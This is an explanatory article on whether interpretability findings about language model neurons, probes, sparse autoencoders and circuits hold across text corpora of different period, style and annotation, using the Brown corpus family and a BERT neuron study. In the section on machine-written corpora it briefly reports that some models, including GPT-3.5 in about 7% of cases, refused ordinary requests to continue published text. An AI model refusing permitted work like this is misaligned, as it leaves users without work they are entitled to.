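# Whether findings about language model internals hold across text corpora of different period, style and annotation

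## What it means for a finding to hold across corpora

Interpretability researchers feed text to a language model, record the numbers it computes internally, and look for patterns in them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examines one neuron in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the neuron responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron in the unchanged model responded most strongly to those about dated historical events.

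If the team had stopped after Quora, it would have had decent evidence for a song-title neuron, but part of that evidence would have been about Quora. A corpus is a defined collection of text with known sources and sampling rules. A finding holds across corpora if a researcher using a different corpus still reaches it. What counts as reaching it depends on the kind of finding.

### What researchers look at inside a model

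A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the model computes internally while processing text.

A neuron is a single position in such a vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron that takes a large value at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and pushes the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value. Few neurons are this selective, and many respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers moved on to other units.

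An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens it can draw on, then copies information from them in proportion to those weights. One of the simplest examples is a head that puts most of its weight on the previous token.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a property of the text from activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is one entry in that dictionary, meant to stand for one recognisable property, such as words of praise. Many papers use "feature" more loosely, for any internal representation of a concept. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers who found it, carries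 out one task. In a well-known example, a group of attention heads lets a model finish "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna".

### Where the text comes in

Researchers study neurons and attention heads by running text through the model, so the sentences they find that activate a neuron most can only come from the corpus they used. Earlier neuron studies had to run a whole corpus. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a method that avoids this, but it covers only the first layer and still needs one calibration text. Adler, Byers and Crovella point out in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) that a head's average attention over a corpus is a statistic of the trained model's behaviour on text, not of the corpus alone. That average still depends on which corpus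 is used.

For an SAE, text is also the data that shapes the tool. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mathcal{H}}\left[\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1\right]$$

where $h$ is an activation, $\hat{h}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, $z$ is the list of feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets how hard training pushes towards few active features. The corpus hides in the subscript: $\mathcal{H}$ is the distribution of activations over whatever text the researchers ran. A property that hardly occurs in that text adds hardly anything to the average, so training has little reason to spend a dictionary entry on it. Text then enters a second time, when people or automated pipelines name a feature by reading the inputs that activate it most. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, accordingly credit an SAE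 with a sparse description of its training data, and hold that a unique set of concepts would need further evidence.

A circuit depends on the text used to define its task. In the first of two lines of research that *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes, researchers define a capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. Changing the queries therefore changes the task somewhat, even if its name stays the same.

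A probe needs labels on top of all this. Labels come from an annotation scheme, the rules by which people or programs label a text, for example for grammar or meaning. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, wrote the dependence out in full. The score of a probe is

$$\text{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$$

with $g$ the probe, $f$ the model, $\mathcal{D}_O$ the data that the model itself learned from, and $\mathcal{D}_P$ the labelled data for the probe. A paper's headline is usually about $f$.

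For the other methods too, a finding is a joint result of a model, a text, a set of labels and a method, though for an SAE the labels are added later, as descriptions of features. The method can matter a great deal. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines different but defensible analyses of the same model and task. The most common conclusion, with 41.1% of the results, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common, with 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. Two analyses picked at random disagreed about 73% of the time on a classification that combined the layers with how widely the behaviour was spread over components. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat it as a general principle that the measurement is part of the evidence, and that researchers should ask how much of an interpretation depends on it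 before they infer anything.

Papers do not always state these dependences. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. One recurring pattern was to state a result from a single data distribution more generally. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, complain that researchers often validate interpretation methods on a handful of very specific examples, whereas ordinary supervised models had to be tested on dozens of benchmark datasets. They want interpretation methods tested on a similar range, including data from curators with different labelling standards.

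### Re-run, transfer, refit

A re-run applies the same analysis to new text. The researcher changes only the sentences and fits nothing, so neuron 221 (the BERT neuron above) stays the same. The re-run tests whether the description of a component is still accurate on other text. The song-title description did not hold.

A transfer check fits a probe or other tool on one corpus and tests it on another. For example, a researcher might train a probe for nouns on news, freeze it, and score it on fiction. This tests whether what was fitted, such as a direction in activation space, still works on text from outside the original corpus. With an SAE, whether a study is a re-run or a transfer check depends on what it measures. Examining what a known feature responds to in new text is a re-run, while measuring how well the original dictionary reconstructs activations from that text is a transfer check.

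A refit repeats the fitting from scratch on each corpus and compares the results, to test whether a researcher who had started from the other corpus would have reported the same thing. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from different variants of one task can share few connections, which is a refit result showing that the answer can be no. It also reports a transfer result on the same circuits, that a circuit from one variant can be poor at reproducing the model's behaviour on another.

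When a method is refit on a new corpus, the claim that a finding holds is incomplete unless it specifies the level at which the results match. Joshi and colleagues note that a concept may occupy a subspace of several dimensions, and that probes trained on different datasets may then each find a different direction within it, depending on which part of the concept is most prevalent in each dataset. Each direction is valid but captures only part of the concept. A researcher who compares only the directions will conclude that the finding does not hold, even though comparing the subspaces might show that it does. Hu and colleagues collect similar cases from other comparisons. Across independently trained SAEs, individual features may be unstable while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. Across training stages, tasks and model sizes, a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant while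 different components carry it out.

The Turing Way, a community handbook on research practice, calls a result reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same answer, replicable if the same analysis of different data gives a similar answer, and robust if a different analysis of the same data gives a similar answer. A generalisable result is both replicable and robust. These definitions do not distinguish re-runs from refits, since both are forms of replication. Transfer fits less well, because the researcher applies an object fitted on the old data to the new data. The terms are also easy to confuse in computing, where the Association for Computing Machinery adopted a definition that swapped "reproducible" and "replicable" relative to an older one.

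### Vintage, style and annotation scheme

Corpora can differ in vintage, style and annotation scheme. Vintage is the period in which the texts were written, so newspapers from 1900 and 2020 differ in vintage. Style is the kind of writing, such as news, fiction, encyclopedia or chat, and it can vary within a single year. Annotation schemes can differ even for the same text. For example, one scheme may tag "running" in "running water" as a verb form and another as an adjective.

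Text from a different period or in a different style gives the model different input, so the activations change. Relabeling the same sentences under a new annotation scheme changes only the targets that the researcher compares the activations with, because the labels are not part of the model's input. If a probe's score drops after relabeling, the cause cannot be a change in how the model processed the sentences.

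Period, style and annotation tend to vary together. A collection of nineteenth-century text will have many novels and newspapers but no chat logs, and its grammar labels may well come from a program trained on modern text. A researcher who compares it with a modern web corpus has changed all three properties at once.

### Changing the text or changing the model

A study can vary the period of a model's training data as well as the period of the text the model is shown. Showing newspapers from 1900 to a current model changes only the text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on a historical corpus of 54 billion tokens. Its training cutoff is 1913, meaning that no later text entered its training data. Comparing its internals with those of a modern model would show something about the effects of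 training, which is a separate question from whether a finding about one fixed model holds on old text.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks when a claim about one model instance should carry over to another. Trott defines an instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. The definition does not include the text that a researcher later shows to the model, though Trott allows in a footnote that particular prompts could be a further axis of variation.

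The difficulty between models is to say what "the same" component would be. In the essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds two heads that track noun phrases in layer 4 of a small model, heads 1 and 2. If someone retrains that model from another random starting point, there is no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this job again, since the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Trott therefore proposes five axes along which mechanisms in two models might correspond:

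- functional: they do the same thing
- developmental: they appear at a similar point in training
- positional: they sit at a similar depth
- relational: they connect to other components in similar ways
- configurational: they occupy similar regions or structures in the space of weights

To try out the framework, Trott followed previous-token heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token, through the training of Pythia models in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starting points per size. Every measurement used the same ten English stories of about a thousand words. The heads emerged after roughly a thousand training steps, or two billion tokens, and the amount of training alone accounted for 95% of the variation in the strength of the strongest head. Their position varied much more than their timing, both between starting points and between sizes.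 Trott measured where the heads attend but did not test what the model uses them for.

Re-running an analysis on a fixed model avoids most of this problem, because head 2 in layer 4 is the same head whatever the input. Refitting brings some of it back, because two SAEs fitted on different corpora have separate dictionaries with arbitrary numbering. Researchers then have to match the entries in one to those in the other, even though the underlying model has not changed.

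### Why a failed check has several possible causes

If a probe for some grammatical property scores well on news and badly on old letters, the model may process the letters differently. The original description may also have been too narrow, with the probe picking up something that accompanies the property in news but less reliably elsewhere.

The letters may also contain less information about the property, in which case no method of reading the activations could do as well on them. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, makes this point about probe scores in general and proposes comparing each score with a floor (the score reachable from simple cues alone), a ceiling (the score reachable from the full input) and the headroom between them. The difference could also come from the labels, if the annotators of the letters followed different rules or made more mistakes. Finally, the corpora may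 differ in whether, and how often, their texts or near copies appeared in the model's training data.

The method can also make results differ between corpora. A fit on a small corpus can give a different result by chance, and so can a slight change in settings. Sometimes the original result already combined more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that existing methods returned a single circuit for a dataset that mixed two tasks, although the model handles those tasks through distinct mechanisms. A new corpus with a different mixture could then yield a different circuit even if neither mechanism had changed. That difference would be an artefact, a result that comes from the text, the labels or the method and not from the model property under study. The original finding may have been an artefact too.

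## How comparable corpora are designed

To compare texts from different years, linguists normally apply the same sampling plan to each year, so that the choice of texts adds as little as possible to the differences between years. The best-known plan comes from the Brown Corpus, a million words of American English from the early 1960s.

### The Brown family

In *Manual of Information*, Francis and Kucera (1964) explain how they compiled the corpus at Brown University. It has 500 samples of about 2,000 words each, all from American prose printed in 1961. Six scholars met in February 1963 to draw up the categories, and each proposed how many samples every category should have. The compilers averaged the proposals and later made a few changes. The final plan had 15 categories, including newspaper reportage (44 samples), academic writing (80), romance (29) and science fiction (6).

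Within each category, Francis and Kucera chose texts mostly at random, using a table of random numbers to pick a publication from a list and then a page in it. The sample began with the first complete sentence on that page and ended at the first sentence break after 2,000 words. They excluded verse, drama, and fiction that was more than half dialogue, and skipped footnotes, tables and captions. For most categories the list covered only the holdings of two libraries in Providence, and some magazines came from a second-hand shop in New York, so the corpus is not a random sample of everything Americans printed that year.

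Other teams then applied the plan to other years and countries. *The part-of-speech-tagged 'Brown' corpora* (Hinrichs, Smith and Waibel, 2007) describes the four central members of the resulting family: Brown, LOB (British, 1961), F-LOB (British, 1991) and Frown (American, 1992). According to Lancaster University's *Categories in LOB/FLOB/Brown/Frown*, the four cover every combination of two periods and two regional varieties.

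The compilers of the 1990s corpora matched publications as well as categories where they could. They sampled newspapers and magazines that had appeared continuously since the 1960s, such as the *Daily Mail* and *Amateur Photographer*. According to *Sampling techniques*, a guide from the Helsinki research unit VARIENG, the Frown team tried to match both the texts and the genres in Brown. Using the same newspaper prevents a difference between newspapers from being mistaken for a change in English, but the newspaper itself can change, as the *Daily Mail* did when it went from broadsheet to tabloid in 1971.

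Corpora get harder to match as their years get further apart. For B-Brown, an American corpus for 1931, the compilers accepted anything from 1928 to 1934. According to the University of Zurich's *B-BROWN*, they used substitute periodicals where a title did not exist yet, and could match fiction only by category.

BE21 covers British English in 2021. Its compiler reports in *A new addition to the Brown Family*, a post from CASS, a research centre at Lancaster University, that academic articles were accepted only if the whole team of authors seemed to be from the UK. This rule had been fairly easy to follow for the 2006 corpus, but by 2021 academic publishing was more international, and the compiler had to pass over many more articles. The same rule therefore selected a less typical part of academic writing than it had 15 years earlier. The fiction came from free Kindle samples, which usually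 contain the opening of a book, whereas Francis and Kucera had started on a random page.

Matched sampling keeps the kinds of writing the same across corpora, but topics still vary with the year. The word "COVID" occurs in 114 of the 500 samples of BE21, although the compiler did not look for texts about it, and unemployment comes up unusually often in the British corpus for 1931. The compiler recommends this family of corpora mainly for studying frequent phenomena, which makes sense for corpora of a million words.

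One objection is that the sampling plan, which dates from the 1960s, is outdated. CASS's *Visiting With The Brown Family* suggests keeping the million-word core in future corpora and adding optional supplements, such as speech, online communication or unpublished writing. These would make a new corpus more representative of its own time, but they would not help with a comparison to 1961 because Brown has no equivalent material.

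### Machine-written counterparts

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, extended the Brown family of corpora to text written by language models. They split each of the 500 samples in BE21, using the first 500 words as a prompt and the remaining 1,500 or so as the human text to compare with the model's continuation. They used 13 models from five companies, ranging from davinci-002, a base model trained only to continue text, to GPT-4.5. For most models they generated one version with no randomness in word choice and another by sampling from the model's full probability distribution. The English part, AI Brown, has 27 million tokens.

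When comparing a neuron's responses to human and machine prose, this design controls topic better than the rest of the family does between years, because both continuations follow the same 500 words. However, the amount of text varies widely between models. From the same 500 prompts, GPT-4 produced about 313,000 words in one version and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 1.35 million. The instructions also differed. Base models received only the text, while instruction-tuned models also received a request for at least 5,000 more words in the same style, because otherwise they tended to summarise or discuss the passage.

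Some models refused requests, including GPT-3.5, which refused 7% of the time in a version that imitated ChatGPT's system prompt. Milička and colleagues removed refusals and opening remarks from the cleaned texts but kept them in the raw files. If models refuse some topics more often than others, the cleaned corpus is also slightly unbalanced in topic.

The phrase "testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in AI Brown, mainly in texts by instruction-tuned models, and 7 times per million in BE21. A feature that responds only to this phrase could therefore be mistaken for a detector of machine writing. A quick test is whether the feature also responds to the texts written by base models, which make up about 4% of AI Brown and rarely contain the phrase.

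### The corpora that interpretability studies use

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in language models that appeared up to July 2025. Of these, 69% tested only English and 91% included English. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. Only 42 studies used benchmarks, and 29 of those used BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other is not. Graichen and colleagues classify the experimental materials as natural text, controlled stimuli, both, or unspecified, but not by period or style, so the review does not show how many findings rest on, say, news from a single decade.

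The table compares seven corpora that researchers can draw on. Three of them are treebanks, meaning that each sentence comes with a grammatical analysis.

| Corpus | Period | Styles | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal text in the Penn Treebank | 1989 | News, mostly financial | About 1 million words | Parts of speech and phrase structure; discourse structure for 385 articles |
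| GUM | Contemporary | 24 spoken and written genres, including news, fiction, interviews and how-to guides | 246,000 tokens in 2024 | Parts of speech, syntax, entities, coreference, discourse structure |
| English Web Treebank | Released in 2012 | Blogs, emails, newsgroups, answer forums, reviews | Over 250,000 tokens | Parts of speech and syntax |
| WikiText-103 | Released in 2016 | Encyclopedia | About 100 million tokens | None |
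| OpenWebText | Released in 2019 | Web pages that Reddit users linked to | About 8 million documents | None |
| FineWeb | Web crawls from 2013 to 2024 | Web pages of all kinds | About 15 trillion tokens at release | None |
| PG-19 | Books published before 1919 | Fiction and non-fiction books | About 28,000 books | Title and publication date only |

The three treebanks hold about 1.5 million tokens between them, and FineWeb holds about ten million times as many. A researcher training a grammar probe needs labelled text and so has little to choose from, while one training an SAE can use almost any text but gets no labels with it. FineWeb's dates, unlike the treebanks', record when a program collected each page, so a page dated 2024 may contain a speech from 1863.

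A corpus can change between releases, so two studies that both use GUM, for example, may have rather little text in common. *All Roads Lead to UD* (Peng and Zeldes 2019) used a version of GUM with 101 documents in eight genres and about 85,000 tokens. *Counting trees* (Dobrovoljc 2026) used a release with 217 documents and 211,920 words. *eRST* (Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues 2024) reports the 24 genres in the table, eight of which exist only as test data.

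In *Why Can't Discourse Parsing Generalize?*, Liu and Zeldes (2023) measured how much worse parsers perform when moved between these corpora. They trained two parsers on Wall Street Journal articles to recover discourse structure, meaning how clauses and sentences relate to each other, for example as causes or contrasts. At grouping text into the right spans, both parsers scored 76.5 on other Journal articles. The parsers scored 65.3 and 66.2 on GUM as a whole, and 71.0 and 67.9 on GUM's news. Matching the style by testing only on news therefore recovered about half of the loss for one parser and less than a fifth for the other. The rest could come from the age of the Journal articles, their house style or differences in annotation practice. The study tested parsers rather than a model's internals, but results from a probe trained on the same articles would be ambiguous in the same way.

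### Separating vintage from style

The problem is worst when a researcher compares old novels with modern web pages, for example PG-19 with FineWeb, because they differ in both period and style.

A researcher needs at least four samples to separate the effects of period and style. Suppose someone trains a probe for nouns and tests it on old news, recent news, old fiction and recent fiction. The accuracy percentages below are invented.

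| | News | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Recent | 90 | 80 |
| Old | 85 | 70 |

Recent text scores 5 points higher than old text in news and 10 points higher in fiction. The average effect of vintage is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(90-85)+(80-70)\right]=7.5$$

News scores 10 points higher than fiction among recent texts and 15 points higher among old ones, so the average effect of style is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(90-80)+(85-70)\right]=12.5$$

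The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the other:

$$(80-70)-(90-85)=5$$

In words, age costs the probe 5 points more in fiction than in news.

Someone who had only recent news and old fiction would see a difference of 90 − 70 = 20 points. This is the sum of the two average effects, 7.5 and 12.5, and the same holds for any numbers in the table. The difference would also be 20 if vintage had no effect and style had an effect of 20, or the other way round. A larger sample of the same two kinds of text would measure the difference more precisely but would not separate the two effects.

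An interaction is harder to estimate than an average effect, and it also depends on the scale. If the four scores are independent and each has a standard error of 2 points, the average effects also have a standard error of 2, but the interaction has one of 4, so an interaction of 5 would be weak evidence. The probe's error rate rises with the age of the text from 10% to 15% in news and from 20% to 30% in fiction. Age multiplies the error rate by 1.5 in both styles, so there is no interaction when the effect is measured as a ratio of error rates. A researcher who claims that old fiction is especially hard should say which scale the claim is about.

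The Brown family supplies all four samples, with a modest gap in time between the older and newer ones. Brown has 44 texts of reportage and 29 of general fiction, and Frown follows the same plan for 1992. The seven corpora in the table above would not be enough, even combined. PG-19 has old fiction and GUM has a little recent fiction, but news text from the older period would have to come from another corpus.

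### What to match and what to report

Even with all four cells filled, the samples can still differ in ways unrelated to period or style.

Length is the easiest property to overlook when matching corpora. The average sample in Brown has 2,029 words. In the release that Dobrovoljc used, GUM documents average about 980 words, and documents in the English Web Treebank average little more than 200 tokens. Most current language models compute the activations at a token from that token and the text before it, so they have less context on average in short documents. A fair comparison uses passages of equal length, measured in the model's tokens, and does not run one text into the next. The starting point of each passage also matters. Samples in Brown start on a random page, so an early "she" may refer to someone named only in earlier text that the sample leaves out.

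Some corpora have no document boundaries. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) used WMT News Crawl, a large multilingual collection of online news in which the sentences of each year are shuffled. This corpus is suitable for counting words but not for studying how attention heads link one sentence to the next.

Topic and vocabulary are harder to control, since matching them too closely removes the differences being studied. BE21 has more first- and second-person pronouns than earlier British corpora, fewer modal verbs such as "must", and far fewer instances of "Mr" and "Mrs". These changes are part of a corpus's vintage, so choosing samples from 1961 and 2021 with equal rates of modal verbs would remove some of the difference in period. "COVID" is a better candidate for control, and a researcher can simply repeat the analysis without the 114 samples that mention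 it.

The same words can also reach the model in different forms. The manual for the Brown corpus lists six versions. In the original, the text is in capitals, with asterisks marking the letters that were capitals in print. Another version leaves out nearly all punctuation, and the version with grammatical tags keeps capitals only for proper names. Where a printed line ended in a hyphen, the compilers sometimes had to guess whether the hyphen belonged to the word. The standard version of WikiText-103 puts spaces around punctuation and replaces rare words with a placeholder. A model splits text in all these forms into tokens differently from ordinary prose. The number of tokens per word is easy to report and can vary a lot. In the work of Milička and colleagues, the same limit of 4,096 tokens allowed about 3,500 words in English and 2,500 in Czech.

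When comparing speech with writing, Dobrovoljc removed punctuation from both, because punctuation in a transcript comes from the transcriber. Dobrovoljc also made a version without false starts and filler words to see whether they were causing the results. Removing punctuation works well for counting grammatical structures. With a language model, it is safer to leave punctuation in the input and exclude punctuation tokens from the measurement, because text without punctuation is an unusual style.

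Old text often contains scanning errors. When scanning software misreads "the" as "tbe", the model receives a string it has seldom seen, usually split into more tokens. These errors are rarely spread evenly. Volunteers have proofread most of the books at Project Gutenberg, the online library behind PG-19, while old newspapers often come straight from automatic scans. In the invented example above, such errors would lower the score only for old news, distorting both the effect of vintage and the interaction. Researchers can address this by proofreading part of the old news and scoring it again, or by adding similar errors to the recent news and measuring how far the score drops.

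Sample size should be measured in texts as well as words. Two thousand words from one novel share an author, a plot and character names, so they carry less information than two thousand words from twenty novels. The Brown corpus has over 12,000 words of science fiction but only six samples, so one unusual book could change the result.

### Labels of unequal quality

Probes also need labels that are equally accurate in each corpus, and even the Brown family does not have them. Hinrichs and colleagues report that its four corpora share one set of grammatical tags but were tagged in different ways. The team converted LOB's tags from an older hand-corrected version, and they are close to 100% correct. A program tagged F-LOB and Frown, and two people in succession then checked every text. The same program, which is about 98% accurate, tagged Brown, but nobody had corrected those tags by 2007.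 If a probe did a percentage point or two worse on Brown (American text from 1961) than on Frown (American text from 1992), the uncorrected tags would be enough to explain it.

A labelling program's accuracy can depend on the text. The program used for the Brown family learned from British English and recognised "MP" after a name as a title but not "MD", so the correctors had extra work with American text. Peng and Zeldes ran a parser trained on Wall Street Journal text over eight genres of GUM, then converted its output to another annotation scheme. Just under 20% of the words were wrong in the result. Some of the worst cases were in fiction, because many stories used a kind of quotation mark that the program mistagged. Correct part-of-speech tags removed that problem. A researcher who had relied on the automatic labels might have concluded that the language model represents fiction differently.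 The conversion also introduced errors, about 10% even when people had first corrected the parser's analyses.

Researchers should check a few hundred labels by hand in each corpus and report the error rates separately, because a single overall accuracy, such as the 98%, can hide differences in label accuracy between corpora.

### What the comparison leaves untested

Researchers hold some factors constant across corpora to attribute a difference in results to the factors that vary. The comparison then can't show whether a result depends on the factors held constant. For example, if every corpus goes through the same tokeniser, a result that depends on that tokeniser can replicate on all of them and still fail with a different one.

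The correctors of F-LOB and Frown left the tagging program's choice alone whenever it was defensible. For example, the program tagged "White House" as an adjective and a noun, and the correctors let this stand, although Hinrichs and colleagues agree that a proper-noun tag would describe the phrase's function better. A probe trained on F-LOB would learn to label this "White" an adjective, and that label would be scored as correct on Frown. The probe would succeed because of the correctors' rule, not because of anything the model encodes about the phrase.

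One of the top ten entries in Juzek's list of English words that AI overuses is "streamlin", because the program that reduces words to their dictionary form sometimes cuts off a final "e". The same program processed every year of news, so comparing years would not expose the mistake. This mistake is harmless because anyone can see it, but an equally consistent error in a grammatical label would be harder to spot.

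Shared tools can also connect corpora that look independent. The grammatical labels in AI Brown come from a program whose English version was trained on the English Web Treebank. If a researcher trains a probe on that treebank and tests it on AI Brown, the test labels come from a program trained on the same data as the probe.

The texts also share some features. Every member of the Brown family consists of published prose, nearly all of it edited, so a finding that holds from 1931 to 2021 has still not been tested on chat logs. Graichen and colleagues document a heavy reliance on English, which means that most syntactic findings come from text with English spelling conventions. A probe could identify proper nouns partly by their capital letters and still pass on English text of any recent period or style. Testing it on German, which capitalises all nouns, would expose theTAG problem. Researchers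 can check whether a finding depends on a shared feature by varying that feature, for instance by labelling a portion of each corpus with a second program or under a different scheme.

### Choosing a modern sample after 2022

A researcher who needs recent text has to decide whether to take it from before or after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Juzek's study suggests that this choice matters even for news.

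To find the words that AI overuses, Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, gave the first half of each to GPT-4.1-mini and compared the model's continuation with the real second half. The score for a word $w$ is

$$\text{LPR}(w)=\log\frac{\ell_M(w)}{\ell_H(w)}$$

where $\ell_M$ and $\ell_H$ are the shares of model and human continuations that contain the word within a window of 12 tokens, with a small correction so that a count of zero does not make the ratio infinite. In English, "emphasize" turned up in 5,180 continuations by the model and 16 by people.

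Juzek then tracked how often the 20 highest-scoring nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of each language appeared in real news. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 of 34 languages, with an average change of +15.1% across all 34. In English the rise was 25.5%. Frequency fell by an average of 4.5% for words that the model and people had used equally often.

The evidence is correlational, as Juzek stresses. The figures also do not estimate how much of the news was machine-written. The mix of websites in News Crawl changes from year to year, and the sentences lack the source information needed to correct for this. In eight languages the words became rarer, in Persian by 33.2%. Some of the words were already slowly becoming more common before 2022. The effect also varies with the length of the word list, and the average increase is 9.9% with 50 words per language instead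 of 20.

The cause matters less for a cross-corpus check than it does for Juzek. News from 2024 differs from news from 2021 in words that a feature might respond to, whether journalists used chatbots, picked up the vocabulary from reading or worked for different websites. When a study compares text from 1961 and 2024, it would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole difference to sixty years of change in English, because some of it comes from this separate, recent shift.

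BE21 avoids most text written by language models because its compiler finished collecting in early 2022. However, a current model is more likely to have been trained on text from that time or earlier than on newer text, which is more likely to contain other models' writing. Using one modern sample from before November 2022 and one from after does not remove either problem, but if a finding holds in both samples, neither problem is likely to have caused it.

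## Reading the same neuron or feature on different texts

BERT's neuron 221 seemed to be about songs in text from Quora and about dated events in text from Wikipedia. In a third corpus, of online novels, the sentences that activated it most described people pulling things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. In a 2021 study, Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Each corpus on its own suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but these meanings differ. The study, which later papers still argue about, covered much more than this one neuron.

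### Patterns in neurons and in random directions

The team used 624,712 texts from four corpora: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 items from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, 203,736 from a random sample of Wikipedia and 198,085 sentences from novels. For each text, they kept 768 numbers, one per neuron, from BERT's last layer. They took these at a special token that BERT adds to the start of its input, which researchers often use to represent the whole sentence. For comparison, they also made random directions, each a sum of all 768 numbers with random weights.

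They then ranked the sentences of a corpus by activation and showed the top ten to two annotators, who noted any property the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or an unusual length. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were seeing the top ten or ten random sentences.

| What the annotators saw | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
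|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The random sentences show that the annotators did not imagine most of the patterns. But random directions did as well as neurons, and there is no reason to think that a randomly weighted sum of neurons has a function in the model. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a function, even within one corpus.

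Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. This figure is harder to interpret than the percentages because one set of ten sentences can show several patterns, and the study does not report how many distinct patterns four random samples from a single corpus would give. There are also only five to eight neuron results for each corpus.

### Why one direction looks different in each corpus

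Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. First, the four corpora occupy different regions of activation space, distinct enough that a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its activations. Second, within each region, sentences with similar content lie close together. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that are not there.

An analogy with a map shows how the regions and the clustering work together. Suppose someone tries to learn what "north" means by visiting the northernmost towns of a country. In Norway these towns are cold and people speak Norwegian, while in Australia they are hot and people speak English. The towns in each group have a lot in common, mainly because they are near each other, but visiting either group wouldn't teach them what "north" means.

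The paper distinguishes three kinds of concept, which also have equivalents on the map:

- A global concept becomes more common along a direction from any starting point. June days get longer as one travels north, wherever one starts.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies. Going north makes it colder in Norway and hotter in Australia.
- A local concept forms a cluster but has no direction. Norwegian speakers live near each other, but no compass direction leads to more and more of them.

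To test whether clustering explains the patterns, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each top sentence's similarities to the other top sentences with its similarities to its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. If the two sets of similarities overlap, the top sentences resemble each other about as much as neighbours do. The overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not (p = 0.0004). The team concludes that the patterns come primarily from local clustering. Since both scores are low, it seems safer to say only that clustering contributes.

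The illusion persisted when the team left out the 1% or even the 10% of sentences furthest from all the others, so a few odd sentences do not seem to explain it. Such sentences were heavily overrepresented on Quora, where the most distant 1% of questions took up 48% of the places in the top tens, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons.

The annotators themselves varied a lot. The most generous recorded 1.6 patterns per direction and the strictest about 0.6.

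*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the BERT result to polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things. On this reading, the neuron responds to both songs and dated events, and each corpus shows one of the two. The neuron should then respond to questions about songs in general, whereas if clustering is the main cause, it may respond only to a group of song questions that happens to lie at the edge of the Quora region. The top ten cannot show which explanation is right, because it leaves out every song question that did not activate the neuron.

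### Counting words along a direction

In another test, Bolukbasi and colleagues used all the sentences and tracked the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in each corpus. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus's sentences by activation, split them into five equal groups and counted each token in each group. A pair of neuron and token passed if the count rose at every step from the lowest group to the highest, or fell at every step. On Quora, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 increased.

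The table shows how many pairs passed and what share would pass if every ordering of the five counts were equally likely and the corpora were independent.

| Corpora in which the pair must pass | Observed | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.7–29.6% | 1.7% |
| Two | 7.4–10.9% | 0.03% |
| Three | 3.0–4.2% | 0.0005% |
| All four | 1.9% | 0.000008% |

The paper itself gives only the 1.7%. Five counts can come in 5! = 120 orders, and two of these pass, the steadily rising one and the steadily falling one. A reader who compares the 1.9% for all four corpora with this 1.7% will conclude that there are hardly any global concepts. But 1.7% is the chance of passing once, and these pairs passed four times:

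$$\left(\tfrac{2}{120}\right)^4\approx 7.7\times10^{-8}$$

There are 768 × 915 = 702,720 pairs, so chance would produce about 0.05 of them. Around 13,000 passed.

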